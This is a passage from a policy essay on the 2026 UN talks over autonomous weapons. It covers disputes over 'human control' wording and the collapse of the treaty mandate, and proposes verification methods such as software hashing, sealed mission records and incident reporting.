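Türkiye also stated for the record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Italy, which had hoped for a more ambitious result, said people exercise the agreed control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the area, the two-hour limit and the list of vehicles, but cannot then recall the munition, could reasonably claim to have exercised indirect control.

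The December draft already called on states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a self-destruct timer would have been enough, even with nobody monitoring the weapon.

A small change in word order may show how states reached agreement. The draft said "human judgement and control", which suggests that both are human. The chair, Türkiye and the United States all speak of "control and human judgment", where "human" clearly applies only to judgment. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both words. In March, the American delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation argued that existing law does not require fixed standards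 of control and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. The new word order probably let the United States accept a requirement for control without accepting the phrase it had rejected.

Russia agrees that human control helps armies comply with the law, but says each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". It sees no convincing case for new restrictions. If every state may choose its own form of control, one could require an operator with a video link, another could count an engineer's choice of threshold, and both would comply with the agreement. Austria warned against such a "myriad of national approaches". It said the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

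The group was firmer about which weapons the text covers. Before adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A particular enemy formation that people pick out beforehand is a specific group of targets, but if they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system falls under the definition. "Armoured vehicles" is a category, so the munition in the example is an autonomous weapon. A drone whose crew never uses its autonomous mode would seem to be one too, whereas under American policy, restricting how crews use a weapon can be enough to classify it as semi-autonomous.

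The ICRC had judged the July draft good enough to start treaty negotiations, but not to adopt as the treaty. Besides the restriction to military objects, it wanted the text to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to do more than restate existing law. It also urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control, but some of that detail was later removed.

### An instrument of undecided form

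The GGE recommended that the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work would continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and the argument there was over the second recommendation.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposed timetables. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

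Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single member's objection can block a treaty however many states support it.

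States failed to agree a treaty mandate just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

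When talks resume in 2027, states will therefore be drafting without knowing whether the result will be legally binding. This could make them more willing to accept precise wording, since a declaration would commit them to less than a treaty. It could also let them put off hard questions until they have settled the legal form. In either case, it might help to set up subgroups for particular legal and technical questions, as the United States proposed in September. A technical subgroup could at least discuss how many test encounters with civilian vehicles a weapon should go through before use.

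States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia. But even South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the subject to a parallel forum, as did India, which wanted further deliberation. A treaty without the main military powers could set strict limits on area and time but still apply to few of the weapons in use.

Other international commitments do not fill the gap. A UN General Assembly resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution on the subject, which Løvold sees as evidence of broad support for international controls. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more specific about testing. Its supporters say they should rigorously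 test military AI within well-defined uses and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The blueprint from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) in Seoul also mentions testing and evaluation. Neither document is binding or sets a maximum error rate, area or duration.

### What an inspector could see

If states did agree on precise rules, they might allow an unsupervised munition to search for at most two hours, only inside an area set before launch, and only if it had made no mistakes in 3,000 test encounters with civilian vehicles. A rival state or an international inspector would then want to know whether an army was obeying these rules.

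An inspector could check some physical features by opening the munition to count its warheads, measure its battery and look for a radio receiver. A munition without a receiver cannot receive an order to stop, which is why the missing antenna was useful evidence in Zaporizhzhia. But the inspector could not tell from a receiver whether anyone is monitoring the munition, or from a three-hour battery whether a timer will disarm the warhead after two hours.

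The timer, the geofence and the recogniser are software, so inspectors would have to check the code on the munition, but they could do so without reading it. The army could give them a hash of the approved version (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file), and they could compare it with the hash of the software on a sample of munitions. If an army had put forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 munitions, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the altered munitions.

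Comparing the hash of the installed software with that of the approved version verifies the software only on the day of the inspection, because a crew could load different software once the inspectors had left. If developers issue a new version every two weeks, inspectors who come once a year will see one of the year's 26 versions. Inspectors also have to compute the hash with equipment they trust, because altered software could report the hash of the approved version.

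A matching hash shows that the software is the approved version, but not how well it works. To judge that, inspectors would want the training data or a test of their own. But Türkiye said that nothing in the GGE's report requires anyone to share training data or source code. In a test, inspectors could bring their own pictures of tractors and buses, have the army run the recogniser on the army's computer, and receive only the number of mistakes. The army would have to trust them not to bring pictures of new camouflage, because a rival could learn from that number alone whether the camouflage works. Inspectors would also have to trust the army to run the same recogniser that it uses in war.

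Compliance with a geofence is even harder to check, because an observer on the ground sees only where a munition struck. If it hit a tractor inside the permitted area, the geofence may still have worked. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a strike outside the area unless they know where the area was, and an army will not publish that in advance because it would tell the enemy where to expect an attack.

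The mines used in the 1991 Gulf War were easier to check because those that failed to self-destruct stayed in the ground, where a contractor could count them.

### Sealed mission records

An army could prove later what limits it had set without revealing them beforehand. Before launch, its computer would write a short file with the munition's serial number, the corners of the permitted area, the start and finish times, the target list and the software version. It would add a long random number, hash the result and send only the hash to a neutral body. If the munition hit a civilian vehicle, the army would hand over the file and the random number, and anyone could recompute the hash and check whether it matched.

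The random number is necessary because mission settings are easy to guess. Without it, an enemy who obtained the hash could compute hashes for thousands of likely boxes until one matched. The army could also send its hashes in daily batches padded with dummies, so that a sudden increase in missions would not reveal an offensive.

Such a record would show that the army had not redrawn the box after the accident. It would also help distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same from outside. A strike well outside the recorded box suggests a technical fault, while a box drawn around a market suggests that the commander was at fault.

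The deposited record would not show that the army loaded those settings onto the munition. An army could also deposit two records for the same munition, one with narrow limits and one with wide limits, and later open whichever looked better. The neutral body could prevent this by accepting only one record for each serial number and launch, but it would have to know how many munitions existed. An army could also refuse to open a record, though refusing after a strike on a bus full of civilians would itself be informative.

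Some states may soon keep fuller records for their own use. The US Senate's draft defence bill would require targeting logs, but these would help American investigators more than outsiders, who would still need permission to see them. States would also need a common format before anyone could compare their records. In 2025 Brazil submitted a paper on a technical standard as a confidence-building measure, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Mission records and test reports would be good subjects for such a standard.

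### Reports of incidents

The December draft said states must have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. Internal reports can help an army correct a fault, but they don't inform anyone outside the army. France said after the adoption that states still had to work out how accountability would operate in practice.

If states did publish incident reports, they would also have to publish the number of missions, because outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate without it. Armies may be reluctant to publish mission numbers, but they could release them a year after the missions, when they would be less useful to the enemy.

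Outsiders could check roughly whether the reports were complete. Suppose an army reports 30 wrongful engagements, and journalists working separately document ten, six of which are on the army's list. The army then seems to report about 60% of cases, which suggests a true total of about 50. This assumes the two lists are independent. If the army mostly admits to cases that journalists have already found, the overlap will be too large and the real total will be higher than 50.

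A reporting duty also puts honest armies at a disadvantage. An army that investigates every suspected wrongful strike will report more of them than one that never investigates, and its critics will quote the figures. States could reduce this problem by asking each army how many strikes it investigated as well as how many it found to be wrongful.

### Sharing how reviews work

The most widely supported proposal, that states exchange information about their practice, is also the least demanding. The December draft encouraged states to voluntarily share their practice on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United States has since called for voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, to build confidence and transparency. India wants states to use the CCW to discuss how they carry out the agreed elements. Such exchanges are the most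 likely of these measures to happen because even states that oppose new restrictions can accept them.

They would show who reviews a weapon, what evidence the reviewers ask for and whether a retrained recogniser counts as a new weapon. A small state with no procedure could copy a good one. But outsiders would learn only about the procedure, not about any particular munition. A state could describe an excellent review process in Geneva even while its deputy minister waived part of it.

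States could make the exchanges more useful without revealing any weapon designs. Each could publish how many autonomous weapons it reviewed in a year, how many it rejected or approved with conditions, and how many civilian vehicles the median test included. These figures would still be self-reported, but if a state had reviewed 40 weapons and never attached a condition to any of them, other governments and its own parliament could ask why.

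### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

Governments that oppose new rules can argue that a limit nobody can check would restrain only the armies that obey it. An army that limited its munitions to fifteen minutes of operation would destroy fewer tanks, and it could not be sure that its enemy was doing the same. This is a serious objection to limits that make an army less effective in combat. It is a much weaker objection to requiring civilian vehicles in the test set, because that would reduce the army's combat effectiveness very little even if the enemy ignored the requirement.

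Much of the law of war already works without inspectors. For example, no inspector checks an enemy's judgements of proportionality, but military lawyers train officers in the rule and courts can sometimes punish those who break it. A precise limit on autonomous weapons would give those lawyers a reason to refuse a mission and engineers a requirement to build to. It would also make a leaked mission file or a recovered memory chip easier to judge, because investigators could compare the weapon's settings with a number instead of arguing over whether they were "appropriate".
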